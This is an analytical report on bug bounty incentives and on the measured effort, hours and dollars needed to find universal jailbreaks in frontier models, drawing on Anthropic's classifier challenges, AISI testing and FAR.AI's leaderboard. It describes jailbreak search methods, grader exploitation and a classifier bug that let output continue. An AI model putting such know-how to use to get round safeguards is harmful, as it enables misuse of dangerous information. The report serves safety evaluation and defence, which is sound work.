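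After the increase, existing participants found fewer vulnerabilities in total, as expected from normal turnover, but more in the most sensitive systems. The higher rewards seem to have redirected them. Newcomers found a larger share of the total than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023, although no more joined than usual. The researchers suggest that most participants come across a bug in their ordinary work and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile, while a few professionals choose where to search based on the pay. If the productive newcomers were professionals who had left other companies' programs, part of what Google gained was lost by those companies, and raising rewards across the whole industry would achieve less.

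Total finds kept rising through September 2025, but finds in the most sensitive systems tapered off late in that period. Perhaps the higher reward paid for a backlog of flaws that skilled people already knew how to look for, and the search became hard again once those were found. By then other companies had raised their rewards and more people were using AI tools, so we can't tell from the data whether this explanation is right.

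### The cost of one more find

A company that raises its rewards pays the new rate for every find, including the ones people would have reported anyway. If finds rise by 37 percent and the average payment rises by 180 percent, the total bill rises to about 3.8 times what it was. Each additional find then costs between seven and eight times the old average payment.

Raising rewards was much better value for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Google's monthly payments for these flaws rose from about $2,500 to $55,400, and it received three more reports a month, so each additional report cost about $17,600. That is only slightly more than the new average payment of $16,600, because Google had received few such reports before and so paid little extra for those it would have received anyway. A company with a limited budget should therefore raise rewards for the kinds of flaw it rarely hears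 about and keep its other rewards unchanged.

### Why estimates of price response differ

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated how price affects reports across many companies. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs from August 2014 to January 2020. In their main models, doubling the average bounty goes with about half an additional valid report per month, and the median program receives four. They put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 and conclude that money is not the main motive for most searchers, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. (Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programs to such companies.)

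Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they couldn't control for severity. Suppose a program pays $5,000 for one severe flaw in March and $200 each for ten minor ones in April. March has a higher average bounty and fewer reports, even though nobody responded to a price. Companies may also raise rewards because they are receiving fewer reports. The study corrects for reverse causation in two other variables, the number of new programs and the time companies take to resolve reports, but not in the bounty.

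Comparisons between programs have the same weakness. Walshe and Simpson found that the average bounty explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how many reports programs received. But a company whose product is hard to break has to pay more per flaw and still receives fewer reports than a company with a carelessly built website.

The HackerOne estimate and Google's overall figure are close. The large elasticities appear only when researchers separate out the flaws that the reward increase targeted. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new searchers care little about the size of the reward and the best ones care more, which fits what happened at Google. An elasticity of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable guide to the total number of reports but a poor one to the rare reports a company most wants. If that elasticity held over a wide range, paying ten times as much would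 bring only about 1.6 times as many reports.

### A bounty program or another engineer

Walshe and Simpson compared the cost of a bounty program with the cost of hiring a software engineer. The average HackerOne program paid out $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and brought in 156 valid reports a year, at about $540 each. They estimated the first-year cost of an engineer in London at $65,133, including recruitment. To match the program's cost per report, an engineer would have to find about 120 valid flaws that year.

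The study doesn't report how many flaws an engineer finds, so it can't show which option is better value. An engineer can also repair flaws and prevent new ones. Sridhar and Ng point out that the $84,000 leaves out platform subscriptions, program management and the staff time spent sifting reports. The cost the study assumes for an engineer is also low for a security specialist.

The estimate of what a program gets for its money is doubtful too. Walshe and Simpson say an organization can expect 13 critical flaws a year, at an average payment of $7,924 each. Those flaws alone would cost about $103,000, more than the average program pays for everything. Walshe and Simpson took the proportion of critical flaws from recent publicly disclosed reports, which are probably more serious than most. Spending also varies widely around the average, with many programs paying $250 a day or less and the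 media company Oath paying almost $1 million a year.

### When a larger contest discourages effort

Gersbach and colleagues ask what happens when people know they are competing for the same reward. In their model there is one flaw and one prize. Each person knows what searching would cost them, and searches only if that is less than the prize multiplied by their chance of winning it. If several people find the flaw, one of them receives the prize at random. The highest cost at which anyone will search is

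prize × (chance that somebody finds the flaw) ÷ (expected number of searchers).

Inviting more people reduces each person's chance of winning, so a smaller proportion of them search. The additional invitations usually make up for this, but they don't in one example where anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw and most people's costs are close to the value of the prize.

| People invited | Chance that each one searches | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
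|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 31.1% |
| 4 | 8% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 6% | 29.9% |

The loss is small, and it starts to reverse at five people. Gersbach and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the loss can't occur when each searcher has a low enough chance of finding the flaw. Discouragement is therefore a weak reason to invite fewer people to a search that most people will fail.

A bigger problem is that inviting more people may not ensure that somebody finds the flaw. Suppose search costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25 times the prize, and each searcher has a 50 percent chance of success. Inviting 10 people then gives a 48 percent chance that somebody finds the flaw, 100 people give 74 percent, and 1,000 give 79 percent. The chance can't exceed 80 percent however many people are invited, because only about three of them will search on average. With more searchers than that,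 even those with the lowest costs would expect to lose money. The limit disappears if some people are willing to search without pay, which makes curiosity and reputation valuable to an organizer.

Adding a paid expert can also lower the chance of success if the expert isn't good enough to make up for the people who then choose not to search. In the two-person example, suppose the organizer hires an expert who finds the flaw 11 percent of the time and competes for the same prize. The chance of success falls from 31.1 to 29.2 percent because the other two become less likely to search.

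*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, which summarizes an earlier version of the model, describes how an organizer can encourage searching by planting a known flaw and paying whoever finds it. This gives people a better chance of earning something while they look for real flaws. The planted flaw adds to the organizer's costs, so it may be best to plant one only some of the time. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* develops this idea further.

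### Splitting a fixed sum

In the model, a single prize attracts the most searchers and equal prizes attract the fewest, but an organizer with a fixed sum may gain by splitting it. Suppose a flaw is worth $200,000 to a company that has set aside $100,000 in prizes. The company invites two people, each certain to find the flaw if they search. Each person's cost of searching is equally likely to be any amount up to $100,000.

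| | One prize of $100,000 | Prizes of $75,000 and $25,000 | One prize of $85,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw | 89% | 84% | 84% |
| Expected payout | $88,900 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Company's expected gain | $88,900 | $96,000 | $96,000 |

Splitting the prize money in two saves the company more in payouts than it loses from a lower chance of finding the flaw, because the company pays the second prize only if both people find it. But a single smaller prize does exactly as well, so a company that can choose the total has no reason to split it.

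Real targets have many flaws, so the nearest equivalent is to pay the full reward to the first person who finds each one. Paying for every break does not have the same effect.

### What AI contests pay for

Jailbreak and prompt injection contests look very cheap. The table compares the prize money in the two Gray Swan contests and Anthropic's 2025 public challenge on Claude, which took an estimated 3,700 hours of work.

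| | Agent challenge | Injection arena | Anthropic's public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 | $162 |
| Per attempt or chat | 10 cents | 15 cents | 18 cents |
| Per break | $2.80 | $4.60 | – |
| Per estimated hour | – | – | $15 |

The injection arena cost $4.60 per break but about $1,500 for each of its 27 strategies. A developer that wants new ideas should budget closer to $1,500 for each one.

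The prizes also pay for only a small part of the work. At a wage of $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours in Anthropic's challenge would have cost $370,000, almost seven times the $55,000 that the winners received. In the model, people search only if they expect to earn at least what the search costs them. So either many contestants valued their time at a low rate, or they wanted something besides money, such as practice, reputation or a job. An organizer can't assume that as many people would work on those terms in a second contest, or in one ten times as large.

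The organizer also has to pay staff to write the scenarios, run the platform and settle disputes. If a person had spent one minute judging each of the injection arena's 67,634 submissions, the work would have taken more than 1,100 hours. At $50 an hour, that would have cost more than the prizes. Automated judges avoid most of this expense, but somebody has to build them and check them for mistakes. Running the models also costs money. If each of the agent challenge's 1.8 million attempts used five cents' worth of computing, the total would be $90,000, or more than half the prize pool.

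### The cost of reading reports

In a software bounty, people usually have to judge the reports, which security teams call triage. Public HackerOne programs draw about 3.5 times as many searchers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. In the old Bugcrowd figures, about 18 percent of submissions to public programs were useful. If checking a report costs $100 in staff time, a company spends about $560 on triage for each useful one. The average program paid $540 in bounties per valid report, so triage would roughly double the total cost.

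AI has made this problem much worse by making reports almost free to write. With a $500 reward, someone who spends $400 worth of time on a report needs an 80 percent chance of being right to break even. Someone who can generate a report for $1 needs only a 0.2 percent chance. If everyone submitted reports of that quality, the company would spend $50,000 checking reports for each real flaw. A higher reward would attract even worse reports, since at $1,000 a 0.1 percent chance would be enough.

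This helps explain why curl's cash rewards and Google's open-source bounty stopped in 2026. But AI tools probably help people find real flaws too. More newcomers found a confirmed bug in Google's main program in 2025, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* suggests that better tools may have made it easier to start.

A company can respond by making reports easier to check or by discouraging careless ones. HackerOne gives priority to people with a good record, which discourages careless reports because they put that record at risk. But this policy also slows down newcomers, a few of whom accounted for much of Google's gain. Requiring a working demonstration of each flaw may be a better filter, since software can often check it and newcomers can supply one as easily as veterans.

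### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI raised its maximum reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025). It announced another increase in November 2026. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

*OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn up to $30,000 and exceptional finds up to $100,000, before bonuses for report quality, loyalty and temporary campaigns. The top rate before bonuses is unchanged from 2025. The loyalty bonuses should help keep existing searchers, while the campaigns pay more for flaws in new features, where nobody has yet found the easy ones. Google's results suggest that these targeted payments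 will do more than a general increase. Besides paying bounties, OpenAI is preparing a security sprint in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use its models to attack its systems.

Jailbreaks have separate prices. OpenAI's safety bounty pays nothing for a jailbreak that only produces rude language or information easily found with a search engine. In 2026, OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in its biology program, which selects participants from applicants. It may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

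For a searcher who values their time at $100 an hour and expects a one-in-ten chance of winning, that increase justifies 50 hours of work instead of 25. If most participants think their chances are closer to one in a hundred, the larger reward justifies only five hours, and those who work longer will mostly have other reasons to search. OpenAI could show what the extra money bought by publishing how many people took part and how many hours they worked before and after the change.

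## The effort needed to break frontier models' safeguards

Three organizations have published estimates of the work needed to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted the hours spent by a crowd, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the hours spent by its own experts, and FAR.AI counted the dollars spent on computing. OpenAI's biology program pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, but the reward doesn't show how much work it takes to find one.

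### A prototype that nobody fully broke

Sharma and colleagues tested a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two separate models, called classifiers, on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request, while the other checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

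About 800 people applied to attack the prototype through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of them, and 183 were active. For two months they looked for a single method that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method got Claude to answer.

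None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and no one's combined reports answered more than six. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest.

Many of the best reports took advantage of the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got Claude to write very long answers that picked up points through length. The partial scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help people obtained. But the total hours also overstate how hard people tested the classifiers, because participants spent some of that time on fooling the grader.

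One report seemed to have succeeded completely because a programming error let Claude continue for up to 128 tokens after a classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report, which is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers. But a real attacker could have used the error, so a developer estimating the effort needed to break a product should count the report.

The prototype was also too strict to sell. It refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

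### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into periods of equal length and counted every period in which a participant had used the system. If the periods were ten minutes long, someone who sent prompts at 10:01, 10:08 and 10:31 would be credited with two periods, or 20 minutes. The true figure would be at least 30 minutes if they had worked on the attack the whole time, but closer to three minutes if they had pasted in three prepared texts while doing something else.

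To correct for such errors, Anthropic surveyed active participants about their hours. It paid $50 per response and told people that the payment didn't depend on their answer. The researchers used the responses to calibrate a bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The survey cost almost $3,000, so it had fewer than 60 responses.

Anthropic usually describes the campaign as "over 3,000 hours", a cautious figure from the low end of the resulting interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that everyone exaggerated, because it comes from resampling the same answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on self-reports may make their estimate too high. If people claimed 25 percent more hours than they worked, for example, the mean estimate of 4,720 hours would fall to about 3,800.

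The number of active participants also depends on how "active" is defined. Anthropic counted people who made at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. This leaves out people who gave up quickly, but it would also leave out a careful attacker who rarely set off the classifiers.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack an updated system for a week. This time somebody found a universal jailbreak.

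| | Prototype bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| People counted | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automated grader available throughout |
| Answered every question | Nobody | 4 entrants |
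| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, including a team of two, did so on the last two days. Sharma and colleagues judged that the team had a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline, because it fed Claude parts of the answer to the last question and needed substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two entrants also passed every question, but neither did so with one method that met the rules.

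The public had an easier task than the invited testers, so the comparison doesn't show that the public was better at jailbreaking. Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards to make them practical, and reported that the updated classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The automated grader let people see quickly whether an idea was working, so they could learn more from each hour. The public also needed answers to eight questions rather than ten. If a method has a 90 percent chance of working on each question, independently, it will work on all eight 43 percent of the time and on all ten 35 percent.

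The 3,700 hours are also much less than the total effort. The challenge attracted 13,960 users, who spent over 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic reported separately on the 339 who passed at least one question, because it wanted to know how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. But passing a question is a result of the search as well as a sign of experience. A developer running another open challenge would probably need about the full 10,000 hours to get the same result, since it can't know beforehand which 2 percent of users will pass a question.

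Attackers in the challenge had some advantages they would lack against a real product. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the attackers had a fixed target. They also had a grader to check their answers, whereas a real attacker can check a recipe for a weapon only by following it.

### Later tests of Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version, which went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. HEAL Security reports that Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, went through more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bounty before launch. Anthropic says the bounty produced no universal jailbreak.

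A researcher soon claimed to have broken Fable 5 anyway. Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute shows why counts of public jailbreaks are a poor measure of the effort needed to break a model. People can post an alarming answer without establishing which model wrote it or whether it would help anyone.

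By September 2026, Anthropic was also grading jailbreaks by severity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A model can meet that standard even if people have found less serious jailbreaks, so the result isn't directly comparable with those of the earlier campaigns. The testers, safeguards and tools also changed between campaigns, so the fall in total hours from 4,720 to about 1,000 doesn't mean that testing became less thorough.

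### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

UK AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attacks aimed at biological misuse on two models released six months apart. The first model took ten minutes to break, while the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak, which AISI describes as about 40 times as much effort.

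Results also vary widely among models of similar age. Davies gives rough times of 30 minutes to break one company's latest model and five hours to break another's. On one model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to developers investing in protecting a narrow set of subjects. A developer that tested only biology would therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed to break its model's safeguards on other subjects.

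Each of these times seems to come from a single search, so it may partly reflect luck. If the time to success is exponentially distributed, one success after seven hours gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 136 hours for the true average. Times should vary less than that when experts work through their ideas systematically, but the institute would still need several testers working independently on each model to show that one model takes 40 times as much effort as another.

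Davies says the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team was more skilled when it tested the second model, the times understate the improvement in safeguards. But counting the work of inventing the public attack used on the first model would make the improvement look smaller.

In more recent tests, breaking safeguards has still taken only hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI in April 2026, to comply with malicious cyber requests. It worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal cyber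 jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours.

### Why expert hours and crowd hours don't convert

Dividing the public challenge's 3,700 hours by AISI's seven does not show that one expert hour achieves as much as about 500 hours from a crowd, even setting aside the differences between the models.

The seven hours exclude most of the time the experts spent learning. By the time of Davies's talk, the team had been attacking frontier models for two years, and it started each new search with its own techniques and its knowledge of earlier safeguards. The 339 people in the public challenge averaged about 11 hours each. If each of them needed eight hours to learn how the system behaved, about 2,700 of the 3,700 total hours went into separately learning the same things.

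The experts' total also counts only the time until they succeeded, while the crowd's total includes the time of people who were still trying or had given up, and any work people did after the first success. The combined hours of all 339 participants therefore don't measure how much effort one success takes.

Finally, the standards for a successful jailbreak differ. AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. Anthropic's public challenge required detailed answers to all eight of its questions. FAR.AI accepts a method that works on three-quarters of the requests in one subject. A method with a 90 percent chance of working on each request would almost always pass FAR.AI's test but would fail Anthropic's more often than not.

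### A price for a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, for FAR.AI) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying combinations of known techniques. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

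Testing ran in stages to save money. Each combination first faced eight forbidden requests in each of five subjects. If it worked on at least half the requests in a subject, it faced 24 more in that subject, and if it worked on half of those, it faced the subject's full set of 72. It counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set. The first stage took 240,000 attempts across four models, while trying every combination on every request would have taken 2.16 million.

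| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These prices cover the use of the models but not the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, which an attacker would have to build or obtain. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes the prices as a relative measure of difficulty for anyone without those tools. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound and applies only to this search method.

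The price also depends on how it is calculated. The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one, and many of Grok's 63 may be variations on the same idea. So Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first confirmed success. They multiplied the cost of an attempt by the average number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations the attacker has to try, with a correction for near-duplicates.

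A quick first check greatly reduces this cost. Confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts. If the attacker first makes eight attempts, and only one combination in ten does well enough to continue, the average falls to 17.5 attempts per combination. In FAR.AI's estimates, checking first reduced the typical cost for a subject from $925 to $164 on Grok and from about $3,300 to $393 on Gemini.

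Both calculations rank the models in the same order, but they rank the subjects differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards on cyberattacks and calls this Grok's weakest subject. For an attacker who stops at the first success, the cost is $206, the highest of the four subjects in which the random search broke Grok. A developer deciding which safeguard to strengthen first would reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used.

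Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. This fits AISI's finding that developers protect biology best, but grading errors may also have contributed. FAR.AI's automated grader missed 33 percent of the attacks that human graders judged successful in biology, and 11 percent in cyber. If it missed a third of successes at random, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent required. The misses can't be entirely random, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is less convincing in biology than in cyber.

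The leaderboard shows results as of July 2026. By September, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, so the two models that withstood every attack were no longer their developers' newest.

### What the red-teamer's experience added

The red-teamer's experience made their combinations far more likely to work than random ones. On Grok, 77 percent of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random combinations, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini, the figures were 46 percent and 2 percent, a ratio of about 26.

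But the red-teamer probably didn't find new weaknesses, because success rates by model and subject were strongly correlated between the two sets (0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weak points more efficiently, by consistently using a few effective techniques and leaving out those that didn't help.

That efficiency may be worth little to someone who needs only one jailbreak. At $100 an hour, an hour of an expert's time costs more than the $58 needed to find a jailbreak for Grok by trying random combinations. The expert is more useful to a defender who wants many examples for training a safeguard, or to an attacker targeting a model on which random combinations rarely work. On the two strongest models, though, the expert's combinations did no better than random ones.

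The test also left out much of what experts do. The red-teamer chose all 500 combinations without tailoring them to any particular model or subject, whereas the AISI testers could develop new attacks for a particular target. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with FAR.AI's combinations, although AISI had needed only six hours to find one before the model's release. At $100 an hour, those six hours would cost $600. OpenAI's repairs in between may explain some of the difference. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone also found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 for that model should therefore not be treated as the cost of breaking it by other means.

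### Are people becoming less useful as attackers?

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models, using attack methods meant to imitate human red-teamers. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. People's abilities stay roughly the same while models improve, so the paper suggests that human attackers may become ineffective against future models.

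This is plausible for attacks that depend on outwitting the target in conversation. But the attack on KataGo showed that a weak attacker can beat a much stronger opponent if it knows a specific flaw. People also differ from weak language models in ways that may matter, such as their ability to spend a week on one idea or ask a colleague for help.

AISI's data also suggest that capability has mattered less so far than developers' investment in safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance, so a developer can't rely on a more capable model to protect itself. This doesn't refute Panfilov and colleagues, because the models in the contest may not yet have been capable enough for the sharp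 fall to begin.

A more immediate problem for human testers is that they make few attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to automated indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with the new model. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have needed about 18 of them for an even chance of success at the old rate and would need about 330 at the new one. A person making 5.5 attempts an hour, as in the 45-minute sessions on stereotyping, would have needed a little over 3 hours to reach that chance before and would need 60 hours now, whereas a program can make 330 attempts within an hour.

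Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled person's attempts may succeed more often than a program's, but trying many ordinary attacks by hand still becomes a worse use of a tester's time as safeguards improve. Developers have responded by automating that part of the work. OpenAI uses attacking models such as GPT-Red to generate its fixed tests. It keeps some attackers out of training to check whether the model resists attacks it hasn't trained on. In some tests the attackers adapt over several turns, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

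An automated method has since defeated classifiers that had largely withstood human attackers.

People still find jailbreaks that developers' automated searches miss. OpenAI used "intensive automated red-teaming" to find universal jailbreaks and strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards against them, yet AISI kept finding new ones before launch. It isn't clear how much of that success came from human effort, because AISI's researchers build automated attacks too. Six hours of an expert's time may include thousands of attempts by a program the expert wrote the year before.

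Expert hours are therefore becoming harder to interpret as a measure of effort. AISI could make its times more useful by also reporting the number of automated attempts, the cost of computing, and whether the decisive idea came from a person or a program. Human effort is losing its value if programs increasingly supply the ideas as well as the attempts. But if people keep supplying the ideas, a few inventive testers may be worth more than before, because a program can immediately try each idea thousands of times.

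## How large a credible red-teaming budget must be

When a red team finds no universal jailbreak, the number of hours it worked puts a limit on how easy one can be to find. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. Finding none in *T* hours therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate of about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a find, the true rate could still be as high as one jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

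The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of hours worked. Participants in Anthropic's prototype bounty spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is between one per 1,080 hours and one per 2,470 hours.

SC Media describes three tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards that found no universal jailbreak. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each.

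| Test | Effort | Rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | One per 330 hours, or per 33,000 attempts |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | One per 670 submissions |
| 10a Labs, trying to create ransomware | 20 hours | One per 7 hours |

We can learn very little from the 20-hour test, because AISI's experts have needed about six or seven hours to break other models. The public bounty also produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks, a rate of one per 500 hours. Because there were only two, the 95 percent interval is wide, from one per 140 hours to one per 4,100 hours.

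A single success is even less informative. Anthropic's public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from one per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours. At the low end, a search of that length would produce any success only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the high end it would produce one or none only 2.5 percent of the time. The 3,700-hour figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effort a universal jailbreak takes.

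### The tester's burden

A developer mainly wants to know whether attackers will succeed after launch. If attackers spend *H* hours in total and find successful attacks at the same hourly rate *r* as the testers, their chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−*rH*). This chance is 5 percent when *rH* is about 0.051. To be 95 percent confident that it is no higher, testers must search for 3/*r* hours without a find, which is about 58 hours for every hour that attackers will spend.

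The hourly rates in the next table are assumptions.

| Attackers' hours (*H*) | Testers' hours | At $50 an hour | At $100 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,800 | $290,000 | $580,000 | $1.16 million |
| 1,000 | 58,000 | $2.9 million | $5.8 million | $11.6 million |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | $29 million | $58 million | $116 million |

The last row is about 290 years of full-time work for one person. This is not an extreme case, because *H* is the combined hours of everyone who attacks the model. Users of Anthropic's public challenge spent more than 10,000 hours on it in a week, and the 3,700 hours above count only those who passed at least one question. A developer willing to accept a 20 percent chance of a break would need about 13*H*.

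A developer could offer a similar but weaker guarantee with less testing by launching a model only if testers find nothing in 7*H* hours. The chance that the testers miss and the attackers then succeed is e^(−7*rH*) × (1 − e^(−*rH*)), which never exceeds 4.9 percent, whatever *r* is. For *H* = 1,000, this takes 7,000 hours instead of 58,000. But this chance is calculated over all models tested, including those the test stops. At the worst-case *r*, 39 percent of models pass, and attackers break about 13 percent of those. A regulator comparing many developers' procedures might accept this, but someone worried about one particular model needs the stricter figure.

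### Better access and stronger testers

The 58-to-1 ratio applies if an hour of testing finds as much as an hour of attacking. If testers are five times as productive as attackers, they need only about 12*H*. Developers can try to raise testers' productivity by giving them access that attackers lack or by hiring more skilled people.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read outputs, grey-box testers can see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box testers can see and alter all of them. The paper cites studies in which attacks on a model's internals revealed dangerous behavior that ordinary prompting had missed, but it doesn't estimate how many hours the extra access saves.

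Some testers already get more access than attackers do. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, and access to its internal safety monitors. With such access, testers can attack one layer of protection at a time. Suppose a developer wants to show that at most one attempt in 10,000 gets past both the model's own refusals and a separate classifier. Testers who attack the complete system need 30,000 failed attempts in a row. If they can switch off either layer, 300 failed attempts in a row against each would show that each lets through at most one in 100, and multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000. But multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently, and a harmless-looking rewording may well get past both.

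The evidence for using skilled testers is mixed. In FAR.AI's experiment, an experienced red-teamer did 12 to 26 times as well as random search on the two weaker models, which need the least testing, but no better on the two stronger ones. The effect of skill is also hard to separate from that of tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers breaking one model with a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts.

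How much credit testers deserve also depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers only novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Professional testers should easily outperform them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) describes much stronger attackers in its rules on protecting model weights from theft. It defines non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. If such a group spent three months on jailbreaks, it would put in about 5,000 hours. Testers of equal skill would then need about 290,000 hours, which would cost $58 million at $200 an hour.

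### Counting partial successes

The rule of three counts an hour that produced a partial jailbreak the same as an hour that produced nothing. Clymer and colleagues instead grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. These grades give a curve for each tester of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent, even if nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

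Suppose that in 3,000 hours, testers find 60 methods that answer at least two of ten forbidden questions, 20 that answer at least four, and 7 that answer at least six. Requiring two more answers cuts the number of methods to about a third each time. If the pattern continues, the expected number of methods that answer all ten is about 0.7, or one per 4,000 hours. Without the partial results, the testers could say only that the rate was probably below one per 1,000 hours.

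This drops the assumption that failures carry no information but adds the assumption that the trend will continue, which it may not. One idea might work on every question at once, or the last two questions might be far harder than the rest. Partial scores can also mislead. In the prototype bounty, many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grader. Developers also don't yet grade jailbreaks the same way. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak gives, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

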